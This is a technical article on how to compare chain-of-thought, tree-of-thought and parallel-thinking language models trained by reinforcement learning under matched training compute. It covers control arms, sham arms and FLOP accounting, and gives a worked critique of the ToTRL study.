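# Comparing chain-of-thought, tree-of-thought and parallel thinking in reinforcement-learned models at equal training compute

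## Reasoning paradigms, reinforcement learning and the problem of extra training

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On hard questions, it usually does better when it writes out its working before the answer. Researchers call the form of this working a reasoning paradigm. In chain-of-thought, the model writes a single sequence of steps. In tree-of-thought, the model lays out several possible next steps, judges them and drops the weak ones. In parallel thinking, the model follows several paths and then merges their results.

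Developers can train a model to use any of these forms by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Papers on this kind of training often report that a tree, or a set of parallel paths, beats a chain. But the model with the new paradigm has often had more training than the model it beats, and extra training helps by itself. In a compute-matched comparison, researchers try to separate the two effects by giving both paradigms the same amount of training compute, measured in a stated unit, before comparing scores.

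### One puzzle as a chain, a tree and parallel paths

In the Game of 24, the goal is to write an expression that equals 24, using each of four given numbers once. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the method, uses 4, 9, 10 and 13 as an example. A chain of thought solves it in three steps: 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10; 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6; and 4 × 6 = 24.

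Suppose the chain had opened with 4 + 9 = 13 instead. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, which no arithmetic can combine to make 24. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) note in *STATe-of-Thoughts* that such errors can spread down the whole chain because the method has no built-in way to revisit a decision. In practice, however, a long chain may contain several failed attempts and restarts, one after another. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a model that wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" before it had received any reinforcement learning.

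Tree-of-thought might start by listing three possible first steps: 13 − 9 = 4 (leaving 4, 4, 10), 4 + 9 = 13 (leaving 10, 13, 13) and 13 − 10 = 3 (leaving 3, 4, 9). It then judges each one, drops 4 + 9 as hopeless, and continues from the other two. Both happen to work, since 10 − 4 and 9 − 3 each equal 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

In parallel thinking, a model finishes several reasoning paths before comparing them. For example, to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, one path finds (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. Another calculates 4 × 9 = 36 and 13 − 10 = 3, divides, and ends at 12. A third finds 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)) = 24. The model then summarizes all three, discards the 12 and gives an answer. *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2025) defines parallel thinking by these two stages, exploration and summary. Its model starts with an ordinary line of reasoning, opens a parallel block when it reaches a difficult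 step, and then returns to the main line with the summary. It can do this more than once per answer.

Self-consistency looks similar but involves no such block. A program samples many complete chains for the same question, none with access to another, and takes the most common answer.

### Three things called tree-of-thought

The name "tree-of-thought" covers three quite different procedures, and a claim that trees helped means something different for each.

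In the original tree-of-thought method, a separate program runs the search. For the Game of 24, the program of Yao and colleagues has the model propose next steps and rate each proposal three times on whether 24 is still in reach ("sure", "maybe" or "impossible"). It then keeps the best five partial solutions and repeats, so one puzzle takes many calls to the model. The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, never change. Extra computation at answer time may therefore explain the paper's reported rise from 4% with a single chain to 74%, but training can't. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, make the same distinction in terms of reward: a score in a search guides only the current answer, while a score in reinforcement learning produces a lasting change in the weights. They add that developers can combine the two by training on the good solutions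 that a search finds.

A model can also write out the tree itself, without a search program. In *ToTRL* (2025), a prompt tells the model to reason as a tree between two tags, and the model writes its proposals, judgements and pruning as text in a single response. Reinforcement learning then rewards the responses that end in the right solutions. Nothing outside the model enforces the pruning, and *ToTRL* acknowledges that its model may still produce partly redundant text and that an explicit search might prune more strictly.

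The last use of trees is only to generate training data. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each question, and a developer can get them by branching from existing attempts. *TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generates six complete responses to a question, finds the tokens where the model was most uncertain, and generates new continuations from those points until there are 30 responses. Branches share their beginnings, which saves tokens. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) estimates that a branch from a random point uses, on average, half as many tokens as a fresh attempt. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) lists several similar methods, including VinePPO, TreePO and TreeRPO.

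At test time the TreeRL model writes one ordinary response per question, so it is a chain-of-thought model trained with tree search, and its results don't show whether a model should reason in trees. The training budget isn't quite equal either. For roughly the same number of tokens, ordinary sampling yields 16 responses per question and TreeRL yields 30. TreeRL therefore learns from 480 responses per update, compared with 256 for ordinary sampling, and Hou and colleagues state explicitly that this means more training computation.

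With written trees and parallel thinking, it is hard to tell whether a difference in performance comes from the form of the answer or the amount of training, because both change together.

### One update step

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made the approach famous. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the model may write working of any length and that the reward depends only on the final outcome.

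Training consists of many repetitions of one update step. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, gives a small and fully specified example, a model with one billion weights that learns grade-school word problems:

1. Draw 32 questions from the training set.
2. Sample eight rollouts for each question. A rollout is one complete response, working and answer together, so this makes 256.
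3. Let the checking program score each rollout, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. Within each group of eight, subtract the group's average score from each rollout's score.
5. Change the weights a little.

The result of the subtraction is the advantage. For a group of n rollouts with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

If only the first rollout in a group of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the average is 0.25. The correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes the advantage as a measure of "how much better or worse" an action is than one would normally expect.

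The weight change then follows the rule

θ ← θ + α × average of ( Aᵢ × ∇ log π(oᵢ | q) )

Here θ is the weights, α is the learning rate (the size of the step), and π(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the model gives rollout oᵢ in reply to question q. The symbol ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. The update raises a rollout's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if its advantage is negative. In the simplest versions, every token of a rollout gets the same credit, so when a correct rollout contains false starts, the update reinforces those too.

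Published methods vary the formula slightly. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the example's values to about +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues advise against this because it gives extra weight to questions that nearly all rollouts get right or nearly all get wrong. *ToTRL* compares each rollout with the average of the *other* rollouts, which gives +1 and −0.33. Murphy shows that this is the same as multiplying the original values by n/(n − 1), here 4/3.

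If the rollouts in a group are all wrong or all right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Hou calculated how this would affect a model that almost never succeeds. With no worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model solved 0.08% of problems, so a group of eight would be entirely wrong 99.4% of the time. A run of 200 steps would have produced 6,400 groups, of which only about 40 would have been useful. With three worked examples, the same model solved 18.3% of problems, and about 80% of groups were useful.

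Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally, which is a problem for new reasoning paradigms. Zheng and colleagues point out that current models have not learned to produce parallel blocks, so there is nothing to reward. They address this with a cold start, in which supervised training on example responses teaches the model the format before reinforcement learning begins.

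### What else changes when the paradigm changes

In a hypothetical case, a base model scores 50 on a mathematics test. A team trains it for 300 update steps to reason in written trees, and its score rises to 60. Nobody trains a chain-of-thought model for 300 steps for comparison.

The team can't tell from its two scores how much the trees contributed. If the missing chain model would have scored 59, the trees added one point. If it would have scored 52, they added eight. If it would have scored 64, the trees lowered the score and the training made up for it.

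Ordinary training can add anywhere from about one point to more than 25, depending on the starting model and the test. No standard figure can therefore be subtracted to account for it, and the missing comparison model has to be trained. In Hou's experiment, 200 steps of ordinary chain-of-thought training took the model from 21.4% to 47.0%, and a repeat run went from 22.9% to 50.3%. In the TreeRL study, ordinary training raised one model's average from 36.0 to 41.6, but a model that already had extensive reasoning training moved only from 63.6 to 64.5.

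Update steps are the most obvious thing that changes along with the paradigm, but the training questions often change too. *ToTRL*, for example, trained on 1,440 Sudoku and letter-arithmetic puzzles, and this practice might well help with other puzzles whatever form the reasoning takes.

The cold start in *Parallel-R1* uses supervised examples built from about 7,000 simple problems, with solutions from another model that had already learned to reason. The examples are meant to teach the tags, but they also contain a lot of competent mathematics.

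Response length is harder to interpret. Exploring several paths usually takes more tokens than following one, and the extra tokens alone can raise accuracy. But length also changes during ordinary training. Hou's chain model went from 107 tokens per response to 136. Liu and colleagues attribute part of such growth to the GRPO formula, which divides each response's loss by its length and so penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. Longer responses after training therefore don't necessarily mean that a model has learned a better way to reason.

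The prompt alone can change a model's score by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks, where it averaged 0.0 with the prompt template from DeepSeek's work and 38.2 with no template. A base model that scores badly under an unfamiliar tree prompt may therefore improve greatly after training mostly because it has become used to the prompt.

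The last issue is tuning effort, which papers rarely report in full. Teams spend more time tuning the method they propose than its rival. Hou tried three learning rates for the same chain-of-thought training. The best one ended at 52.6% after 80 steps, while a rate three times higher peaked at 47.8% and then fell to 37.2%. A team that ran its baseline at the higher rate and its new method at the best one could report a fifteen-point advantage even if the new method had no effect.

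The source of an improvement matters to someone deciding what to build, but not to someone who only wants to download the better of two finished models. A new paradigm may need a cold-start dataset, a new reward and sometimes changes to the model itself. For example, one variant in *Parallel-R1* alters the attention mechanism so that the paths cannot attend to each other. If the ten points in the invented case came from 300 extra steps, running 300 more steps of chain-of-thought training would achieve the same gain with less work.

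Readers judging a claimed advance need to know whether the gain would survive if the rival method had the same budget. Wei and colleagues found reporting in the neighbouring field of tree search so uneven that they propose a standard format for stating how much computation each result used. The budget is even harder to state in training studies because it has more parts, and the first thing to check is which of its models a study actually trained.

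## Choosing the models to compare

Which models a study has to train depends on the claim it is meant to support. "Tree-of-thought training helps" could be any of three claims. The first is about a recipe, and says that a particular model improved after a particular training. The second is about the paradigm, and says that a model trained to reason in trees beats the same model given equal training in chains. The third is about structure, and says that the branching and pruning themselves cause the gain, rather than the new prompt, new tags or longer answers that come with them.

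The recipe claim is by far the easiest to support, but writers may be tempted to present evidence for the recipe as if it supported the paradigm.

### The smallest set of models for each claim

Researchers call each model in a comparison an arm. Testing the recipe claim requires two arms, the untrained model and the new-paradigm model. "Untrained" here means that the model has not had the training under study, though it may have had a lot of other training. Comparing only these two arms can't show which part of the recipe caused any improvement.

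For the paradigm claim, a study also needs a continued-training control. This arm starts from the same model as the new-paradigm arm and gets the same questions, the same reward and the same amount of training, but it goes on reasoning in a chain. The comparison that matters is now between the two trained models. (What counts as "the same amount" is a separate problem, since equal numbers of steps can involve very unequal numbers of tokens.)

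The untrained model is still worth keeping in the comparison, because training can make the control worse. *Native Parallel Reasoner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one copy of a four-billion-weight model to reason in parallel and another to reason sequentially, using the same 8,000 questions. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the parallel model scored 65.0, the sequential model 62.0 and the untrained model 63.7. The parallel model therefore beat the sequential one by three points but improved on the untrained model by only 1.3. The sequential run may have had poor settings, or the model may have already absorbed all it could from that kind of training. Either way, a control that scores below the untrained model is a weak one, and nobody would notice the problem without the untrained model's score.

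Testing whether the branching structure itself helps requires one more arm, a sham that gets the new tags, the new prompt and the extra length, but no real branching. For example, the sham model could write a single line of reasoning split into pieces labelled as branches, with each piece continuing the last. If it scores as well as the tree model, branching contributed little to the gain.

### Training paradigm against test prompt

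A model that practised one form of reasoning can take a test in another. A tree-trained model will usually still answer a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt, and a chain-trained model will make some attempt at a tree-of-thought (ToT) prompt. That gives six possible scores:

| Further training | Tested with a CoT prompt | Tested with a ToT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | B |
| Chain-of-thought | C | D |
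| Tree-of-thought | E | F |

The differences between cells estimate different things:

- B − A is the effect of the tree prompt on a model that has never practised it.
- C − A is what ordinary further training adds.
- E − A is what tree training adds when the model goes back to reasoning in chains.
- F − B is what tree training adds when the prompt asks for trees. It includes simply getting used to the prompt.
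- F − A is the gain from the whole recipe.
- F − C is the paradigm comparison, with each trained model tested in the form it practised.
- E − C and F − D compare the two kinds of training under a single test prompt.

B is a poor baseline on its own, because an unfamiliar format can cripple a model. When Wu and colleagues forced their parallel format on a model from the outset, its score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, dropped from 47.5 to 17.5.The paradigm comparison can also be split in two:

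F − C = (F − E) + (E − C)

F − E is the benefit that the tree-trained model gets from writing a tree in the test, and E − C is the difference between the two kinds of training when both models write chains. If a team found that its whole advantage came from E − C, tree training would be a good way to make a chain-of-thought model, which would not need to write trees for users.

### *ToTRL* in the grid

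*ToTRL* is useful because it reports four of the six cells. It starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba that already writes long chains of thought in its "thinking mode" and can also answer with that mode off.

The training set was half 6×6 Sudoku and half alphametics, sums in which each letter stands for a digit. An alphametic could have up to four solutions, and the prompt asked for all of them. A response earned +1 if it passed the format checks and listed every solution and nothing else. Any other response earned −1, even if it listed three solutions out of four.

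Training had two stages. For the first 1,080 puzzles, the prompt included an empty thinking section, which kept the model from falling back on its usual chain of thought. Thinking mode was back on for the remaining 360. The rationale is that a model trained heavily on long chains is hard to teach anything else in thinking mode.

The trained model improved on both kinds of puzzle it had practised, from 0.660 to 0.800 on 6×6 Sudoku and from 0.930 to 0.973 on alphametics. It also improved on five kinds it had not:

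| Puzzle | Qwen3-8B, CoT prompt | Tree-trained model, ToT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 crossword | 0.378 | 0.508 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Knights and knaves (who is lying?) | 0.950 | 0.986 |
| Poker 24 | 0.468 | 0.603 |
| Make 24 | 0.614 | 0.661 |

The paper also lists four other reasoning models, all of which score lower than the new model on each of these puzzles. They came from different developers and were trained on different data, so the new model's higher scores are not evidence that tree-of-thought is better.

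The two columns above are cells A and F, which means that the training and the prompt both change between them. A separate ablation (an experiment that removes or swaps one ingredient) supplies B and E. Averaging the five tasks gives this:

| Further training | CoT prompt | ToT prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.518 | 0.448 |
| Chain-of-thought on the same puzzles | not run | not run |
| Tree-of-thought | 0.538 | 0.604 |

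The tree prompt lowered the untrained model's score by 0.070 on average. Most of the loss came from knights and knaves, where the score fell from 0.950 to 0.700. After training, the tree prompt raised the score on all five tasks, by 0.066 on average. This change of 0.136 is good evidence that the training made the tree prompt useful, which the main results alone could not have shown.

With the chain prompt, training made little difference: 0.518 became 0.538. *ToTRL* describes the improvement as consistent across tasks for both prompts, but the crossword score with the chain prompt actually fell, from 0.378 to 0.350. (With 50 crosswords in the test, that could easily be noise.)

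The row that would settle the paradigm claim is empty. One model had reinforcement learning on 1,440 puzzles and the baseline had none. Putting the known numbers into the formula gives

F − C = 0.066 + (0.538 − C) = 0.604 − C

so trees beat chains here only if a chain-trained model would have scored below 0.604. It would have needed to gain 0.086 over the untrained model to draw level. Ordinary training sometimes adds much more than that and sometimes much less, and nothing in the study narrows it down.

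Cell E does not separate the general benefit of puzzle practice from the benefit of the trees. The tree-trained model gained only 0.020 under the chain prompt, but we can't treat that as the whole benefit of practice and credit the other 0.066 to the trees, because the model was tested in a format it had not practised. A chain-trained model would be as familiar with the chain prompt as the tree-trained model is with the tree prompt. It might also have learned to finish within the token limit and to lay out its answer in the format the checker accepts, neither of which requires a tree.

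*ToTRL* improved on Qwen3-8B more on puzzles with few solutions, although the paper describes its advantage as "most pronounced on puzzles with many solutions". On Poker 24, the gains were 0.200 and 0.250 for puzzles with one and two solutions, but only 0.050 and 0.037 for puzzles with three and four. On Make 24, the gain was 0.100 with one solution and zero with four. Exploring many branches ought to help most when there are many solutions to find, so the pattern the paper describes would have been a further argument for the structure claim. The figures don't refute that claim, but they remove one of the reasons for believing it.

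The tree-trained model got the chain prompt on the mathematics tests, so those results measure E − A. The average on three sets of competition problems rose from 0.689 to 0.750, which suggests that puzzle training carried over to mathematics. But chain-of-thought training on puzzles might carry over just as well. *ToTRL* cites an earlier project, Logic-RL, in which reinforcement learning on logic puzzles improved a model's mathematics without any tree prompt.

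### A stage ablation that also changes the amount of training

*ToTRL* also tests whether its opening stage, with thinking mode off, was necessary. A model trained with only the later stage averaged 0.521 on the five puzzles, compared with 0.604 for the model trained with both. The paper concludes that the opening stage is crucial.

But that stage contained 1,080 of the 1,440 puzzles. The paper mentions no extra puzzles for the model that skipped it, so that model apparently trained on only 360. If each batch held nine puzzles, as the stated batch size suggests, the model that skipped the stage had 40 update steps and the full model had 160. The opening stage may have helped because thinking mode was off, or because it gave the full model four times as many training puzzles.

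With the tree prompt, the average score rose from 0.448 after no puzzles to 0.521 after 360 and 0.604 after 1,440. These scores fit quite well with the explanation that more training simply produced a better model, although three points are too few to rule out a special benefit from the opening stage.

The remedy is to train a model with thinking mode on for all 1,440 puzzles. If it also reaches about 0.60, the opening stage is unnecessary. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *OPE*. Their method alternates between training the model to write short outlines of different approaches to a problem and training it to solve the problem by following an outline. Accuracy rose after the switch from outlines to solutions, but either the switch or the additional training steps could have caused the gain. They therefore trained another copy on outlines for the same number of additional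 steps. The copy that switched did consistently better, so longer training alone did not explain the gain.

### The run that would fill the gap

The missing arm for *ToTRL* would start from the same Qwen3-8B and train it for one pass over the same 1,440 puzzles in the same order, with the same batch size, learning rate, limit of 16,384 tokens and number of rollouts per puzzle. It would keep the all-or-nothing reward and the request for every solution. The prompt would ask the model to reason step by step instead of as a tree, and neutral tags would replace the tree tags. The paper does not state the number of rollouts, so its developers are best placed to run this arm.

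The next step is to test the resulting model with both prompts, using the same puzzles, mathematics problems and limits on thinking length. These results fill cells C and D.

The original schedule turned thinking mode off for the first 1,080 puzzles to break the model's habit of reasoning in a chain. The chain-of-thought control should keep that habit, so copying the schedule exactly might handicap it. It would be safer to train two versions of the control, one with the original schedule and one with thinking mode on throughout, and to choose between them on a separate set of puzzles before looking at the test. The original run used four A100 graphics processors, so two more runs of that size would take little compute by the standards of the field.

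If C scored near 0.60, trees would have no advantage on these puzzles, though the recipe would still work. If it scored near 0.54, trees would be ahead by about 0.06, which would be evidence for the paradigm claim. The untrained model may do badly with the tree prompt because it has never written trees, or because it is weak at following any complicated instruction on a puzzle. D would help distinguish these explanations. If chain training alone raised the tree-prompt score from 0.448 to, say, 0.55, much of the improvement that looks like learning to use trees would come from learning to do puzzles.

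### Later studies that trained both models

No later study seems to have run this comparison for trees that the model writes out itself. Several papers with "tree" in the title use trees only during training, as TreeRL does. On Qwen3-8B, *TreeAdv* (2026) reaches 61.99, against 60.55 for ordinary GRPO, with about 23% fewer tokens per answer. Both arms used reinforcement learning, so the control is sound, but the experiment tests a training algorithm.

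*TSLM* (2026) comes closer. It compares a model that generates trees with a chain-of-thought model, a chain model trained by GRPO, and an external tree search. It also includes an arm trained on entire search traces flattened into a single sequence. This arm helps test the structure claim because it learns from the search's dead ends as well as its successes, but without a tree format.

*Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares fairly well-matched arms on puzzles. Its new reasoning method is for diffusion models, which can fill in a text in any order. After preliminary training, the chain-of-thought arm scored 70.5% on 4×4 Sudoku and the new arm scored 72.3%. Each then had 500 steps of reinforcement learning. The new arm therefore started 1.8 points ahead, which a reader should subtract from any small final lead.

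The fullest evidence comes from parallel thinking. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen3-8B, as *ToTRL* did, and trained a parallel model and a sequential control with the same reinforcement learning settings. On the 2024 AIME, the original model scored 76.0, the control 78.3 and the parallel model 79.9. Without the control, the full 3.9-point gain could have been credited to parallel thinking, although ordinary training accounts for 2.3 points of it. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the parallel model scored 71.9, slightly below the control's 72.2.

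Lian and colleagues wanted faster answers rather than higher accuracy, and they shortened the longest path through a response from an average of 15,100 tokens to 13,200. The parallel model also had supervised training on thousands of example responses, and the paper's phrase "the same training setup" doesn't make clear whether the control had equivalent training.

Guo and colleagues addressed that problem with a control that learns from the same number of supervised examples as the outline model and then has the same 270 steps of reinforcement learning, but writes its solutions without an outline. Over six mathematics benchmarks, a single solution from the outline model was correct 38.5% of the time, against 35.5% for the control. With a majority vote over four solutions, the scores were 40.5% and 36.6%. Before reinforcement learning, the control had led by 30.3% to 27.6% on single solutions,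 so a study that stopped there would have rejected the method. The reinforcement learning is matched only in steps, because during outline training the model also has to write four further solutions to score each outline, which adds a lot of text.

| Study and test | Untrained | Chain-trained control | New paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 76.0 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| Lian and colleagues, six tests | – | 72.2 | 71.9 |
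| Wu and colleagues, eight tests | 63.7 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| Guo and colleagues, six tests, single solutions | – | 35.5 | 38.5 |

The differences between the last two columns range from −0.3 to +3.0. Wu and colleagues report a much larger headline gain of up to 24.5 points, but it comes from a weaker starting model, which went from 39.9 to 64.4 and has no reported sequential control. Where they do report a sequential control, the lead is 3.0 points, and some of that may come from the modified learning algorithm that the parallel arm also used.

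This suggests that a good part of a gain measured without a control would probably disappear if one were added. It doesn't show what a chain-trained arm would have scored in *ToTRL*, where the tasks and the paradigm are different.

### Building a sham arm

A continued-training control can show that tree training beats chain training, but a sham arm is needed to test whether the branching is the reason.

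*X-Tree* (2026) contains a working example, though its trees are in the training data, not in the model's reasoning. It trains software agents to carry out tasks on websites, using past attempts split into reusable parts and arranged in a tree. On WebArena, a benchmark of such tasks, the resulting agent scored 22.9, compared with 19.9 for an agent trained on whole attempts without a tree and 17.9 for one trained on a random tree.

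Only the right tree helped, and the random tree used as a sham did worse than no tree at all. The method therefore gains 5.0 points over the sham but only 3.0 over the ordinary alternative. A study that used a sham like this instead of a chain-of-thought control would exaggerate its result.

Earlier results on written reasoning conflict. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) trained small models from scratch on problems with step-by-step traces that a program could check. Models trained on traces unrelated to the problem did about as well as models trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

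*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found the opposite when it deleted, inserted or shuffled the steps in its training examples. With two-thirds of the steps deleted, the model wrote nine times as many tokens as the base model and used 45 times as many reasoning keywords, but its accuracy did not improve to match. Shuffling the steps kept the responses long and lowered accuracy sharply. The results may differ because this paper trained an existing language model, while Valmeekam's models had learned nothing else. A researcher therefore has to train a sham to find out how it will turn out.

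Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model writes its own examples, whereas in supervised training the researcher decides what the sham examples contain. A sham arm may therefore learn real branching if branching increases its reward. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes a model that first learned to imitate a depth-first search, which follows one option to its end before trying the next. After GRPO training, the model had developed new search strategies that no longer matched the examples it had imitated.

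An arm's label therefore doesn't guarantee what the finished model does, so researchers should count the branches in every arm's responses. *ToTRL* doesn't report this count. Lian and colleagues report that 85.2% of their model's responses contained a parallel block, compared with 27.3% for the most accurate *Parallel-R1* variant from Zheng and colleagues. Branching at test time can't explain that variant's correct answers in the 72.7% of responses without a parallel block.

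The sham's format can also affect the model's reasoning. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) describes an attempt to vary a model's answer format while holding its reasoning fixed, but changing the requested format changed the reasoning too. The researchers also planted a wrong conclusion at the end of the reasoning to check that the final answer depended on the reasoning. They had decided in advance that the answer should follow the planted conclusion at least 90% of the time. It did so in 10.3% of cases with one answer format and 50.0% with another, because the model worked out its own answer again. They reported that they had failed to build the control and did not claim that format had an effect.

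A sham arm for tree-of-thought needs a similar test, fixed before training. The sham's responses should match the tree model's in tags and length but contain few or no real alternatives. If the sham fails this test, the study can't yet support the claim about structure, but the comparison between tree training and chain training is still valid.

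## Choosing the unit in which training is matched

A continued-training control must get the same amount of training as the model with the new paradigm, but a team could measure that amount in at least seven ways. The choice can decide the result, because a tree usually takes more text than a chain, so two arms with the same number of update steps may differ by a factor of two in computation.

| Unit | What it holds equal | What can still differ | Claim it suits |
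|---|---|---|---|
| Update steps | Changes to the weights | Rollouts and tokens behind each change | Each update teaches more |
| Distinct questions | Exposure to training data | Attempts per question, length | The method gets more out of scarce questions |
| Rollouts | Scored attempts | Length of each attempt | The method needs fewer attempts, where scoring is the main expense |
| Generated tokens | Text sampled | How much of the text is used for training | The method makes better use of sampling |
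| Arithmetic operations | Calculation | Speed, and how the budget is divided | The paradigm makes better use of training compute |
| Accelerator-hours | Hardware rented | Efficiency of chips and software | The method is cheaper on this system |
| Elapsed time | Waiting | Number of machines | The method finishes sooner |

Arithmetic operations are the best main unit for testing a claim that tree-of-thought beats chain-of-thought. Matching steps or rollouts favours whichever method generates more text, and training hours depend partly on engineering unrelated to reasoning. But a team with only a thousand checkable puzzles might reasonably care more about how many questions each method uses than about how much computation it needs.

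Matching training by elapsed time can favor parallel thinking in particular. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that each new token in a chain needs its own pass through the network after the previous one. Separate paths can be generated at the same time, so a parallel arm might complete more training in a day than a chain arm on the same machines.

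### Estimating operations from tokens

FLOPs are floating-point operations, in practice single multiplications and additions. When a model with N parameters (weights) processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how the error depends on the weights and on the inputs to each layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about 4N, for a total of about 6N per training token. This rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025) gives a short derivation.

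In reinforcement learning the model first generates the text and then trains on it, so

operations ≈ 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on)

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) computes this sum at every step and adds up the results. If the program trains once on everything it generates, the total is 8N per token.

Many training programs do more than this. Some pass the finished text through the model again to recompute the probability of each token, which adds 2N. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes that pass and gives a total of 10N. Others compare the model with a frozen reference copy to stop it drifting too far from where it started. This also adds 2N, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives 10N with this comparison and 8N without it. A program that does both needs 12N, which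 *sGPO* (2026) uses as a cautious upper bound. To save memory, some programs also repeat the forward pass during the update, which adds another 2N, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes.

The same constant can therefore cover different operations in two papers. *Neural Thickets* (2026) also uses 8 for GRPO, but its 8 consists of a forward pass, a reference pass and a backward pass, and leaves out generation.

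Within a single study, the constant often doesn't matter because it cancels when both arms use the same model and procedure. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) therefore reduces its FLOP comparisons to ratios of token counts. The constant doesn't cancel if one arm discards some of its rollouts or trains on the same ones twice.

The rule also leaves out attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on the earlier ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, ignored it because it was typically under 10% of the total. Long reasoning changes that. For a model with L layers of width d and a sequence of S tokens, attention adds about 2LSd operations per token to the forward pass. A standard model has about 12Ld² parameters, so

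attention ÷ everything else ≈ 2LSd ÷ 24Ld² = S ÷ 12d

With a width of 4,096, this comes to 6% at 3,000 tokens, 12% at 6,000 and 33% at 16,384. Doubling the length therefore slightly more than doubles the compute.

The number of operations also doesn't translate directly into time. Generating a token means loading all the model's weights from memory, so the chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed ordinary GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model. Each step took 106 seconds of generation and 104 seconds of updating, although by the rule generation needed only a third as many operations as updating.

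### An invented run of 300 steps

Suppose a team trains two arms from the same 8-billion-parameter model. (All the numbers are invented.) Each arm gets 300 steps, with 128 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, for a total of 307,200 rollouts. Chain-of-thought (CoT) responses average 3,000 tokens and tree-of-thought (ToT) responses 6,000. Each token takes 8N, or 64 billion, operations.

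| | CoT, 300 steps | ToT, 300 steps | CoT, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 307,200 | 307,200 | 614,400 |
| Tokens | 0.92 billion | 1.84 billion | 1.84 billion |
| Operations | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

At equal steps, the tree arm gets twice as much computation as the chain arm. To match it, the chain arm needs about 600 steps, or about 630 if the team counts attention. The chain arm then gets twice as many updates and sees twice as many questions, or the same questions twice. Someone who favours trees could fairly object to this if questions were the scarce resource. When the responses differ in length, no schedule can equalise computation, updates and questions all at once.

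The calculation assumes that response lengths stay constant, which they rarely do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the median rollout grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens. Suppose instead that the invented chain responses grow steadily from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens over the first 300 steps, and the tree responses from 3,000 to 9,000. The averages are still 3,000 and 6,000, so a team planning from them would still give the chain arm 600 steps. But if the chains keep growing at the same rate, they reach 6,000 tokens by step 600, and the arm will have used 2.46 billion tokens, a third more than the tree arm. To match the tree arm's total, it should have stopped at about step 494.

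Nobody can know beforehand how many tokens a run will generate and train on, so budgets have to come from logs. The program should record both counts at every step and save the weights often, so that the team can compare the two arms at points where their running totals match. A constant learning rate makes this much easier, because a schedule that decays towards zero requires the team to choose the last step in advance.

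### Rollouts that cost compute and teach nothing

Equal totals can still buy unequal amounts of learning, because some groups of rollouts all get the same reward and so teach the model nothing. For a question that the model solves with probability p, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the chance that all G rollouts agree as

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight rollouts per group, under 1% of groups provide no learning signal when the model solves half its attempts, but 66% provide none when it solves one in twenty. An arm just switched to an unfamiliar tree format may well start near the one-in-twenty rate. It would then use compute on every rollout but learn from only a third of its groups, while the chain arm learns from nearly all of them.

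Some training programs drop these groups, and some of those also sample replacements. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes two runs that generated 1,152 responses per iteration and dropped the uninformative groups without replacing them. By the last logged iteration, one run kept 432 responses and the other 240. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, does sample replacements. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) found that this multiplied the number of samples generated for a batch by three to nine. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that the "steps" reported in papers using this method are usually learning steps, and that there are perhaps five times as many sampling steps.

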